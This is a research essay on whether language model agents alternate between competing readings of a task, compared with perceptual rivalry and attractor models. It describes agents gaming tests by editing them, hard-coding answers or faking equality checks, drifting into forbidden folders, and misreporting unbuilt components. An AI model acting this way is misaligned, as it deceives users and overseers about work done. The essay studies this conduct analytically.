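# Do language model agents switch between competing interpretations of a task during a run?

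## The question and the rival explanations

A language model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly querying a language model for the next action and carrying it out. People use such agents to repair software, operate websites and search for information. An attempt at a task, called a run, can last hundreds of steps, and agents often behave inconsistently over that length. An agent may trace a bug for an hour, then disable the check that exposed it, then go back to the bug.

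An agent that behaves inconsistently may be switching between two sensible interpretations of its instruction, much as a person sees first one figure and then the other in an ambiguous drawing. Random variation around a single interpretation could look similar, as could gradual drift from the goal, an early choice that differs from run to run, or neglect of the instruction. No published study appears to have measured repeated switching between interpretations directly, so the evidence has to come from experiments on related questions.

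### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a text, called the context, from the user's instruction, some standing rules and a description of the available tools. The model processes the context and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the model's reasoning and the tool's output to the context, and sends the context back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. One round of reasoning, action and observation is one step.

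Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat a run as a single chain of text that grows at every step. In symbols:

$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k$$

Here $C_k$ is the context at step $k$, $G_k$ is what the model generates from it, $R_k$ is the environment's response, and $\oplus$ joins one piece to the next. Everything the agent did earlier is therefore input to what it does now. Codex makes every request self-contained, so information carries over between steps only through the context or the files the agent has changed. The context has a maximum length, and when it grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. This step, called compaction, may remove details of how the run began.

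Within each step the model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, in a series of layers. The last of these lists, a vector $h$, gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $z_i = w_i^\top h + b_i$, where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are fixed values from training. A separate procedure, the decoder, turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random:

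$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how much the draw favours the top candidate. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next moves. At $T=1$, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, passes the case to a human with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and refuses with probability 0.019. About one run in five would therefore pass the case to a human, even though the activations are the same in every run. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.453 at $T=2$.

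The model computes its activations without random sampling, so under controlled conditions the same text produces the same activations. But live data and the way servers group requests also add variation, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs differ even at temperature zero.

One different token can change a tool call, which changes the observation that then stays in the context. A random draw can therefore start a lasting change of course as easily as a momentary slip, so calling an agent's behaviour "random" does little to distinguish the explanations. They differ in whether the agent then returns to its earlier behaviour or continues with the new one.

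### What counts as a reading

A reading is one definite interpretation of what the task asks for, and it favours some actions over others. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "make the failing tests pass". Tests are short programs that run parts of a larger program and compare the results with expected values. On the repair reading, the user wants a working program, and the failing tests are symptoms of a fault. On the pass reading, the user wants the tests to report success, by any means. Most users mean the first, but the instruction fits both. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when it encountered failing tests. The benchmark makes the two readings conflict by altering the tests to contradict the written specification, so that only code that violates the specification can pass.

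Four kinds of action in their transcripts fit the pass reading alone:

- The agent edits the tests.
- It writes code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer.
- It replaces the ordinary check for equality with one that always reports a match.
- It keeps a count of earlier calls, so that a function can give two different answers to the same input.

Other actions fit only the repair reading. The agent might fix the same bug in a function that no test covers, or add a stricter test. It might also leave a faulty test failing and tell the user. *EPISTEME* (2026), a study that reuses the benchmark, treats this as the right response when a test conflicts with the specification.

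Most of an agent's steps are consistent with either reading of its task. Listing files, running the test suite, studying an error message and correcting the line that caused it make sense under both, so a record of these steps can't show which reading the agent is using. Two readings can also differ very little. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a programming task whose prompt names a flag for whether a text display is following its newest line. On one reading, the flag is true whenever the view is at the end. On the other, automatic scrolling must also be on. The readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. Agents took the first reading in all 30 runs that Yao and colleagues audited, so an instruction can be ambiguous without leading agents to interpret it differently.

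How much an action reveals about an agent's interpretation of the task also depends on the circumstances. An agent may delete an obsolete test as part of a legitimate fix, but Zhong and colleagues ruled out that explanation by forbidding changes to the tests.

An agent's written reasoning is a second source of evidence. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, had agents rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. In one run without access to the tests, the agent described its goal as "matching reusable pieces rather than a demo". In another run, with access, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the program that runs the tests). These goals are close to the two readings of the running example. But some of the agents' final reports list library components that are missing from the delivered code, so an observer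 has to check what an agent writes against what it does.

Two readings of a task, $r$ and $r'$, differ if the probabilities of taking an action $a$ in context $c$, $P(a \mid c, r)$ and $P(a \mid c, r')$, differ in some contexts that the agent can meet. This definition doesn't assume that a model has beliefs or a separate internal part for each reading. Whether anything in the activations corresponds to $r$ is a separate empirical question.

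### Five explanations

Under *switching*, the agent moves from one reading to the other within a run, stays there for many steps, and may later switch back. For example, it might look for the fault for eighteen steps, write code to fit the expected answers for the next twenty, and then resume looking for the fault. Both readings have to be stable, meaning that the agent tends to keep following either one once it has started.

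*Diffuse noise* needs only one reading. The agent is repairing the program throughout, and now and then an unlikely token produces an odd command that the following steps do not build on. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure something related. They sample a model many times on the same task and split its error into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

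They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". The measure compares outcomes across samples, so noise, switching and early commitment would all produce a high value.

*Drift* is gradual movement away from the original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, give the example of a coding agent that at first respects a limit on which files it may change, then slowly extends its edits into forbidden folders. In the failing-tests task, a drifting agent would begin by fixing the causes of the failures, later accept narrower patches, and end with patches that work only for the tested inputs. Drift can also level off partway, as in the conversations that *Drift No More?* (2025) describes.

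Under *early commitment*, the agent settles on one reading near the start of a run and keeps it, but may settle on the other reading in a different run of the same task. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) calls commitment "premature" only when it prevents a useful revision, since settling early on the correct reading does no harm. Drift and early commitment are competing explanations of failure. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues for gradual drift over a single early mistake, whereas *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) places the decisive step early, usually before or at the agent's first edit.

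Another possible explanation is *task insensitivity*, in which the agent has no interpretation of the task to switch from. It chooses actions from the surrounding context and makes little use of the task description. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task with the meaningless string "xxxx" and found that models often went on acting, although they could have asked what the task was. An agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf has an obvious next move whatever its instructions, and so does a coding agent with an error message that points to line 40. The coding agent might seem to switch interpretations whenever the latest output suggests something new.

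The table shows the idealised record of the failing-tests task under each explanation, assuming an observer can label the steps that reveal the agent's interpretation as "repair" or "pass".

| Explanation | One 50-step run | Ten repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Long blocks, e.g. repair in steps 1–18, pass in 19–38, repair in 39–50 | Many runs contain both kinds of block; the changes fall at different steps |
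| Diffuse noise | Repair throughout, with isolated stray actions | Much the same mixture in every run; strays fall at scattered steps |
| Drift | Repair at first, then a slowly rising share of pass actions | A similar slope in most runs, at varying speed |
| Early commitment | One reading from the first few steps to the end | Some runs are repair throughout, others pass throughout |
| Task insensitivity | Actions follow the latest output or the habitual next move | Runs that meet similar contexts proceed alike, even under a different instruction |

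Averaging over runs can hide these differences. If ten runs each change abruptly from repair to pass, but at different steps, their average is a smooth slope that looks like drift. Five runs of pure repair and five of pure pass give the same overall proportions as ten runs that each split their time equally between the two readings. Distinguishing the explanations therefore requires the order of actions within each run, a comparison between runs, and statistical tests that use both. Testing for task insensitivity also requires an experiment that changes the instruction, because only that can show whether the agent was using the original one. Agents may also combine the patterns, for instance by committing early in most runs and switching in a few.

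### Changes of method and justified revisions

An agent that abandons a patch and rewrites the whole function has changed its method, but if it still aims at a working program, it has kept the same interpretation of the task. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes this distinction precise by representing a faithful execution as a set of possible action sequences, which may differ in the order of steps or in the tools they use. Departing from one sequence is therefore not evidence that the agent's goal has changed, because the new sequence may also belong to the set.

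*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) gives human coders a scheme that also separates changes of goal from changes of method. Coders record a change when the agent halts or replaces the original task, or ranks another above it, but not when it retries or finds another way to reach the same goal. The scheme does not separate arbitrary changes from justified ones. For example, it counts as a change an agent's sensible decision to stop navigating so as not to disorient a patient further.

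To make that second distinction, an observer has to look at what came just before the change. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs its evaluator to find the output or error that triggered a new plan and judge whether it justified the change. In the clearest case, the user supplies the reason. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) studies users who revise their requests partway through, where an agent that kept its first goal would be at fault. Likewise, if the coding agent finds a note that the tests' expected values are out of date, it has good reason to propose changing them.

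Repeated failure is harder to classify. Suppose an agent tries five times to repair a program, fails each time, and then hard-codes the expected answers. This should count as a change of interpretation even though it has an identifiable trigger, because the failures give the agent new information about the difficulty of the task but not about what the user wants.

### Why the answer matters

Engineers have several remedies for inconsistent agents, and each suits some of the five explanations better than others. The simplest is to run the agent several times and combine the results, for example by majority vote. This works well against diffuse noise because stray errors seldom coincide, and Hägele and colleagues report that combining samples lowers the inconsistent share of error. If the agent instead commits early to one reading, voting makes the more common reading even more likely to prevail.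 When each run has a 70% chance of settling on repair, a majority of eleven independent runs will favour repair about 92% of the time. When the chance is 40%, the majority will favour repair only about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Voting also fails to correct drift that affects every run in the same direction.

Clarifying an ambiguous instruction addresses the cause of competing readings, so it should reduce both switching and early commitment. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested clarification separately from the removal of sampling randomness. Clearer instructions made agents more reliable, while deterministic decoding helped some models and hurt another. Clarification helps much less when an agent barely uses the instruction.

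If the agent is drifting from its goal, restating the goal during the run should help, and *Drift No More?* reports that reminders reduce drift. If the agent is switching between interpretations, the wording of the reminder matters. Repeating "make the failing tests pass" would still allow the agent to edit the tests, so the reminder would need to say something like "correct the program and leave the tests alone." If the problem is task insensitivity, even an accurate restatement can fail. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

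Monitoring the activations could give early warning of a switch if the two readings produce distinguishable activations and the difference appears before the behaviour changes. If agents instead commit early to one reading, the monitor would need to compare several runs at the same step. Mehta and Datta built a monitor of this kind that predicts from three partial runs how much the full runs will vary, but it cannot distinguish an agent that has settled on the right answer from one that has settled on a wrong one.

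## Alternating perception and attractor networks

An agent's context grows at every step, so any change in its behaviour could be a response to something new. Studies of human vision avoid this difficulty because perception can switch while the image stays the same. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either the lower-left or the upper-right face can appear to be in front. A person who keeps looking sees the two arrangements alternate. A similar alternation, called binocular rivalry, occurs when each eye is shown a different image, such as a face to one and a house to the other. Charles Wheatstone studied it in 1838, and researchers have since examined it more closely than any other kind of perceptual switching.

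### What viewers report

Viewers usually report one percept (the interpretation they currently see) at a time and switch abruptly to the other. Huguet and Rinzel (2015), in *Multistability in Perception Dynamics*, call this exclusivity. Exclusivity isn't absolute, because different percepts can dominate in different parts of the image. Levelt (1965), in *On Binocular Rivalry*, reported that when one eye sees a set of bars and the other sees bars at right angles to them, the result resembles a changing mosaic. Only one bar is visible wherever two should cross, but which set it belongs to may vary from place to place. Brascamp, Klink and Levelt (2015), in *The ‘laws’ of binocular rivalry*, report that this patchwork becomes more common as the images get larger. If an experimenter flashes the bars very briefly, viewers see an ordinary grid, because the competition takes roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds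 to settle.

Viewers can slow the alternation by attending to one percept, and a strong bias in the image towards one interpretation also slows it, but Huguet and Rinzel note that a switch still comes if the viewer looks for long enough. According to *General Validity of Levelt's Propositions Reveals Common Computational Mechanisms for Visual Rivalry* (2008), trying to hold one percept affects binocular rivalry and figures like the Necker cube in similar ways, though to different degrees.

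The time for which a percept lasts, its dwell time, is irregular. In nine of the ten observers that Levelt recorded, the mean dwell time was twice the standard deviation. A gamma distribution fitted the data:

$$f(t) = \frac{\lambda(\lambda t)^3}{3!}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

This gamma distribution describes the total wait for four random events in succession, each occurring at a rate $\lambda$. Levelt estimated an average of 0.65 seconds between events, which gives a mean dwell time of 2.6 seconds. If a single random event ended each percept, dwell times would follow an exponential distribution. With the same mean, about 22% of percepts would end within 0.65 seconds, compared with about 2% under the gamma distribution. A percept that has just appeared is therefore unlikely to vanish at once, so whatever causes the switch seems to need time to build up. Other skewed distributions fit the data about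 as well, so there is little support for exactly four events, but the rarity of very short dwell times is a robust finding.

Alternation also occurs in hearing, touch and smell. When a high and a low tone alternate, listeners may hear one galloping melody or two separate streams, and at intermediate tempos they switch between the two. People differ widely in how fast they switch, but Brascamp and colleagues report that a person who switches slowly on one visual display tends to switch slowly on others.

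### Levelt's propositions

Levelt wanted to know how the strength of each image affects the alternation. An image's strength is its capacity to suppress the other, which increases with its contrast and with the number and sharpness of its edges. An image shown to one eye alone stays visible however faint it is. Levelt therefore reasoned that its dwell time in rivalry must depend on the strength of its competitor:

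$$\bar t_L = f(s_R), \qquad \bar t_R = f(s_L)$$

Here $\bar t_L$ and $\bar t_R$ are the mean dwell times of the left and right images, $s_L$ and $s_R$ are their strengths, and $f$ decreases as strength grows. The equations imply that strengthening the left image should shorten the right image's periods of dominance without lengthening its own. Levelt tested this by blurring the left image or lowering its contrast, and the left image's mean dwell time did not change.

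Later experimenters varied the strengths of both images and found that Levelt's result depends on the unchanged image being strong. If the unchanged image is weak, strengthening its competitor mainly lengthens the competitor's own dwell times. Brascamp and colleagues revised Levelt's four propositions accordingly:

1. Strengthening one image increases the share of the time for which viewers see it.
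2. Widening the gap in strength between the two images mainly lengthens the dwell times of the stronger one.
3. Widening the gap also slows the alternation.
4. Strengthening both images equally usually speeds up the alternation, though the effect may reverse when both are barely visible.

The slowing in proposition 3 follows from the longer dwell times in proposition 2. Proposition 1 is close to a definition, because researchers now often identify a strong image by how much of the time it dominates. The proposition can fail if they measure strength another way. In *Levelt’s laws do not predict perception when luminance- and contrast-modulated stimuli compete*, Skerswetat, Formankiewicz and Waugh (2018) paired patterns formed by differences in brightness with patterns formed by differences in contrast. The more visible pattern did not always dominate more of the time, and none of the propositions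 held for that pairing.

The revised propositions apply to many displays other than binocular rivalry. *A functional theory of bistable perception based on dynamical circular inference* (2020) gives the example of a Necker cube with an added cue, which increases the time viewers see the arrangement it favours. In another display, moving dots look like the surface of a transparent, rotating sphere. Viewers switch between two directions of rotation, most often when the leftward and rightward dots are about equally bright. Exceptions include very large rivalry images, which can produce results closer to Levelt's original propositions. By analogy, an agent that switches between readings should do so most often when the instruction supports both about equally, and rarely when one reading is much more natural.

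### Mutual inhibition and attractors

Most models of these findings contain two populations of neurons, A and B, each active during one of the percepts. Each population inhibits the other. In a simplified version of the equations that Huguet and Rinzel give, the activity $r_A$ of population A changes as follows:

$$\tau\frac{dr_A}{dt} = -r_A + f(I_A - \beta r_B)$$

The term $I_A$ is the input from the image, $\beta$ is the strength of the inhibition from B, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the activity responds. The function $f$ converts total input into activity, and the term $-r_A$ makes activity fade when input stops. Population B follows the same equation with A and B swapped.

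The simplest choice of $f$ is a step function, which gives full activity (1) when the total input is above zero and none (0) otherwise. Suppose both images supply the same input $I$, and the inhibition $\beta$ is stronger than $I$. If A is active, B receives $I-\beta$, which is negative, so B stays silent. A then receives $I$ without inhibition and stays active. The reverse state, with B active and A silent, is stable for the same reason. The two populations can't both stay active, because each would inhibit the other, and they can't both stay silent, because the images would excite them. A slight imbalance decides which one becomes dominant.

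Each of the two stable states is an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The set of starting states that lead to an attractor is its basin. Both terms come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and they became common in neural network research largely through a model of memory that John Hopfield published in 1982. A Hopfield network consists of many units, each with a value $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One unit at a time adds up the values of the others, weighted by the connections $w_{ij}$, and takes the sign of the total. If the connections are symmetric, no update can raise the quantity

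$$E = -\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

Hopfield called this quantity the energy. The network keeps moving to states of lower energy until changing any single unit would no longer lower it. To store a pattern with values $\xi_i$, one can set $w_{ij}=\xi_i\xi_j$. In a network of 100 units, any starting state that matches the pattern in more than 50 places then changes until all 100 match. These starting states form the pattern's basin. A state with fewer than 50 matches ends at the opposite of the pattern, which is a second attractor.

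We can picture the competition between percepts as a ball on an energy landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge. The ball's position represents the network's current state. Each valley floor is an attractor, and the slopes leading down to it are its basin. If a small push moves the ball up a slope, it rolls back down. In this fixed landscape, the ball stays in the valley where it first settles, so mutual inhibition explains why people see one percept at a time but not why their perception switches to the other.

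### Adaptation

Many models end each period of dominance through adaptation, a gradual loss of responsiveness in neurons that have been active for some time. The equations then need another variable, $a_A$, which slowly follows the activity of A and reduces its input:

$$\tau\frac{dr_A}{dt} = -r_A + f(I_A - \beta r_B - g a_A), \qquad \tau_a\frac{da_A}{dt} = -a_A + r_A$$

The constant $g$ sets the strength of adaptation, and $\tau_a$ is much larger than $\tau$. While A is active, $a_A$ rises and A's effective input falls, while B is silent and recovers from adaptation. In the landscape, the occupied valley becomes shallower and the empty one deepens. If adaptation is strong enough, the occupied valley disappears and the ball rolls into the other, where the same process begins. Huguet and Rinzel point out that models of the circuits that drive opposing muscles in walking and breathing have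 a similar arrangement of mutual inhibition and fatigue.

Adaptation can cause a switch through *release* or through *escape*. In release, the dominant population adapts until it falls silent, which removes the inhibition on the other. In escape, the suppressed population recovers until it becomes active in spite of the inhibition. With the step function, equal inputs and $g=1$, the regular dwell times in the two cases are

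$$T_{\text{release}} = \tau_a \ln\frac{I}{1-I}, \qquad T_{\text{escape}} = \tau_a \ln\frac{1-(I-\beta)}{I-\beta}$$

The release formula applies when $I$ is between 0.5 and 1 and the inhibition is stronger than $I$. The escape formula applies when $I$ is at least 1 and exceeds the inhibition by less than 0.5. Increasing $I$ from 0.6 to 0.8 lengthens the release dwell time from $0.41\tau_a$ to $1.39\tau_a$, because a more strongly driven population takes longer to fall silent. Under escape with $\beta=1$, increasing $I$ from 1.2 to 1.4 shortens the dwell time from $1.39\tau_a$ to $0.41\tau_a$, because the suppressed population needs to recover less.

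People switch faster when both images become stronger, so their behaviour generally fits escape. Brascamp and colleagues cite further support from an experiment in which changing the contrast of the suppressed image affected the timing of switches more than changing the contrast of the dominant one.

Adaptation may also explain why a widening gap in strength mainly affects the stronger image's dwell times. Recovery from adaptation is fast at first and then slows. When the suppressed image is weak, its population must recover almost completely before it can take over, and it approaches the required level slowly, so a small change in that level greatly changes how long the stronger image dominates. The weaker image's dwell times are short and end during the fast part of the recovery, so the same change hardly affects them.

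### The case for noise

When a network alternates through adaptation alone and the images stay constant, all its dwell times are equal, whereas those of human viewers vary widely. Modellers therefore add random fluctuations, or noise, to the input of each population. In many early models, adaptation still caused the switches, and noise only made the periods less regular.

Moreno-Bote, Rinzel and Rubin (2007) reversed these roles. Their network of simulated spiking neurons has two attractors, and without noise it never switches. In the landscape, both valleys persist, and noise pushes the ball about until a chance series of pushes carries it over the ridge. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long this takes on average:

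$$\bar t \approx C\,e^{\Delta E/D}$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, $D$ is the strength of the noise, and $C$ depends on the shape of the landscape. Lowering the ridge by $D$ makes the average wait about 2.7 times shorter. Slight adaptation can therefore greatly change when a switch happens, even though it cannot cause one by itself.

The main evidence for this arrangement comes from the statistics of dwell times. According to Huguet and Rinzel, if strong adaptation drove the switches and noise only disturbed them, dwell times would cluster symmetrically around their mean, but those of human viewers have a long tail. Successive dwell times would also be correlated, because a population that has been dominant for unusually long needs a long time to recover, which tends to give the other percept a long period too. Huguet and Rinzel describe these correlations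 in human data as absent or insignificant, although Brascamp and colleagues cite studies that found modest ones.

Noise without adaptation also fails, but because it gives exponentially distributed dwell times, with far too many short ones. Combining noise with weak adaptation works better. Just after a switch, the newly occupied valley is deep and the ball rarely escapes. Adaptation then makes the valley shallower, and noise eventually pushes the ball out. Moreno-Bote's summary of the work, *Noise-induced alternations in attractor models of perceptual bistability*, states that realistic dwell times require a precise balance between noise and adaptation.

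Later studies largely accepted the need for balance and tried to locate it. *Multi-stable perception balances stability and sensitivity* (2013) fitted a family of models to 24 sets of measurements from different observers and displays. For 21 sets, the best fit fell in the same narrow range, some distance from the boundary at which the network's behaviour changes qualitatively. In this range, percepts are fairly stable but still respond to changes in the image. A review, *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* (2014), describes the result as an intermediate regime that neither noise nor adaptation dominates. It adds that displays with three interpretations also raise the question of which percept comes next. Huguet and Rinzel report that the order depends partly on what the viewer has recently seen.

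A good fit to dwell times doesn't prove that the brain has attractors. In "winnerless competition" models, no state is stable. The system approaches one state, lingers near it, and then moves toward another. Huguet and Rinzel note that these models can also reproduce the distribution of dwell times and Levelt's propositions. Several internal mechanisms could therefore produce a record of long stretches of one interpretation with abrupt changes between them, whether in a person or an agent.

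### Alternation as sampling

Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Multistability and Perceptual Inference*, start from the task that vision has to perform. The brain has to infer a scene from ambiguous images, and Bayes's rule gives the probability of each possible scene:

$$P(\text{scene}\mid\text{images}) \propto P(\text{images}\mid\text{scene})\,P(\text{scene})$$

In binocular rivalry, this distribution has two peaks, one for each eye's image. Calculating it exactly is impractical for realistic scenes. Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain instead draws samples from it, and that the current percept is the latest sample.

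The method of sampling explains why a percept lasts. Independent samples from a distribution with two equal peaks would switch peaks about half the time. Gershman and colleagues instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample is a random modification of the previous one. Their simulated scene is a grid of points, each with a weight that determines how closely it resembles the left or right image. Neighbouring points tend to have similar weights. For each eye, other variables mark regions whose input the model should ignore, as if something were blocking the view. The program visits the variables in random order and redraws each one based on its neighbours and the two images. Because each new value tends to stay close to those of its neighbours, most of the grid keeps to one interpretation for a long time. Gershman and colleagues count a change of percept only when at least nine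 tenths of the points agree on the other image.

This procedure yields roughly gamma-distributed dwell times without adaptation. Each point takes a random, approximately exponential time to change, and many points must change one after another before the percept changes. The sum of such waiting times has a gamma distribution, much as in Levelt's account of four events. The simulation also produces patchwork percepts, which become more common with larger images, and waves in which a new percept appears in one place and spreads. It reproduces the contrast effects behind the revised propositions. A high-contrast image is hard to dismiss as a blocked view, so it dominates for long periods against a faint image but not against an equally clear one.

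Sampling, unlike adaptation or noise, offers a purpose for alternation. When two scenes are nearly equally likely, a system that samples visits both. If it always settled on the more probable scene, it would lose the information that the other was nearly as likely. But Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that their model retains only the latest sample. To represent uncertainty, some other part of the brain would have to collect the samples over time, and they leave that part for future work.

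The sampling account also overlaps with the network models. Gershman and colleagues show that a simplified version of their procedure is equivalent to a network of randomly firing neurons, with terms that act like mutual inhibition. They point out that Hopfield networks belong to the same mathematical family as their scene model. When the units of a Hopfield network update with some randomness, the network settles into an attractor for a while and eventually leaves it. The same network can therefore be described as sampling from a distribution or as moving between attractors under noise.

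Gigante, Mattia and colleagues (2009), in *Bistable Perception Modeled as Competing Stochastic Integrations at Two Levels*, describe alternation as a repeated competition among many small populations of neurons, each of which jumps at random between two states. Support for an interpretation builds up through these jumps until it crosses a threshold. The researchers were looking for a mechanism that needs neither fatigue in individual neurons nor a single pair of competing populations.

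*Binocular rivalry reveals an out-of-equilibrium neural dynamics suited for decision-making* (2021) extends this idea to a model with separate pools for evidence and for decisions. When one interpretation dominates the decision pools, feedback suppresses the evidence for it. Evidence for the alternative then recovers until it exceeds the evidence for the current percept by enough to overturn the decision. The paper treats positive correlation across two or three successive dwell times as a general feature of alternating perception, and its model reproduces this correlation. It also argues that models based on adaptation and noise don't preserve the shape of the dwell-time distribution as image strength varies, and that sampling models don't capture the effect of image strength. The criticism of sampling models is too broad, since the one by Gershman and colleagues reproduced the effect of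 contrast in both conditions they simulated.

### The ingredients of alternation

The models propose different mechanisms, but in all of them a system alternates only if its interpretations compete, the current one persists for a while, and something then ends its dominance. When the competition is weak, the interpretations can blend. Viewers of two faint or very similar images often see a mixture of both, and an agent whose interpretations compete weakly might edit a test and repair the program within the same few steps. Without persistence, the system would switch interpretations from moment to moment, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in an agent's record.

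If interpretations compete and the winner persists, a system never changes its interpretation unless something ends the winner's dominance. Medrano and Sajid (2024), in *A broken duet*, use a system without such an ending to model misunderstandings in conversation, such as a listener who hears "ship" when the speaker says "sheep". Their model uses the Lorenz equations, whose solution, with the usual settings, circles one of two regions and jumps irregularly to the other, even without random noise. Medrano and Sajid choose settings that separate the regions into two attractors, so the starting point determines which interpretation the listener reaches and keeps, which is the pattern of early commitment. To alternate between two stable readings of a task, an agent would therefore also need some counterpart to adaptation, to a sufficiently large random push or to the suppression of evidence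 for the current reading. Whether language models have one is a separate question.

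## Why a language model might keep or change its reading

At every step, the model has to infer its task again from the context, much of which the agent wrote. Whether the model keeps its reading therefore depends on how it infers a task from context and how the agent's earlier actions affect that inference.

### Inferring the task from the context

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the context without further training, an ability called in-context learning. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. A biography stays a biography throughout, so a model must infer what kind of text it is in order to predict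 its next word well.

In their theory, each training document has one hidden concept $\theta$, drawn at random, which governs the whole text. The best possible prediction averages over the concepts:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_\theta P(\text{next}\mid\text{context},\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\text{context})$$

By Bayes's rule, each new example raises the weight $P(\theta\mid\text{context})$ of the concepts that made it probable and lowers the weight of the others. Xie and colleagues proved that the concept behind the examples eventually outweighs all others. The two main conditions are that the training data includes that concept and that each example carries enough information about which concept is correct to outweigh the error from the prompt's odd format. The format is odd because few real documents jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's. Small networks trained on artificial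 text of this kind learned from examples in their context, and the hidden concepts in the training text were crucial to this result.

A reading of a task can play the part of a concept. With two readings $r$ and $r'$, and a context made up of pieces $x_1, x_2, \dots$, Bayes's rule becomes a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(r\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(r'\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(r)}{P(r')}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},r)}{P(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},r')}$$

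The left side is the log odds of $r$. The first term on the right is the log odds before any evidence, and each later term adds the evidence from one piece of text. Suppose a model gives the pass reading of "make the failing tests pass" a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19. After three actions that are each three times as probable under the pass reading as under the alternative, the odds are 27 to 19, a probability of 59%.

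Xie and colleagues' theory describes an ideal predictor of a simplified kind of text, so its relevance to real models has to be tested empirically. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that their result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### The belief-dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested a formula of this kind on real models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They filled the context with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered as a particular persona would, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question as that persona would.

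They also steered the models, which means adding a vector to the activations to change behaviour. To find the vector, they averaged a model's activations over two contrasting sets of examples and subtracted one average from the other. Their formula combines both influences:

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the persona, $c'$ is its absence, $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of steering. The constant $b$ is the log odds with no examples or steering, and it is negative for a persona the model would not normally adopt. The constant $a$ sets the effect of steering, which shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the context contains. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the examples, and an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 makes each further example count for less. Bigelow and colleagues fitted all four constants to the data.

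The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds reach zero, at a crossover point

$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With the illustrative values $b=-8$, $\gamma=2$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $a=4$, the probability of a persona-like answer without steering is 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 9, 50% after 16 and 88% after 25. Steering with $m=0.5$ adds 2 to the log odds at every number of examples and moves the crossover from 16 examples to 9. A few more examples or a little steering can change behaviour a lot near the crossover, but the same change has almost no effect far from it.

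The formula predicted crossover points well on data held out from the fitting. Across personas and steering strengths, predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula also predicted the behaviour of the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted personas after only a few examples. It failed under very strong steering, when answers became nearly random, and steering had no clear effect on some other models.

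These crossovers resemble changes of reading, but they don't show that a model alternates between readings. The researchers wrote all the examples, and every example favoured the same persona, so the odds could cross zero only once. Nothing in the formula would bring them back. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sequences of examples, so it doesn't show how steadily the odds move within any one context.

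### When a model supplies its own evidence

During an agent's run, much of the new evidence comes from the agent's own actions. The following derivation of what happens then is original here, although each step is standard probability theory. It rests on four assumptions:

- The task has two readings, $r$ and $r'$, and neither changes during the run.
- The model gives $r$ a probability $\pi_k$ at step $k$ and updates it by Bayes's rule, using the whole context.
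- The model draws each action $G_k$ from the mixture $\pi_k P(G_k\mid C_k,r)+(1-\pi_k)P(G_k\mid C_k,r')$, where $C_k$ is the context.
- The environment's responses are equally probable under both readings. The output of a test, for instance, depends on the code and not on what the user wants.

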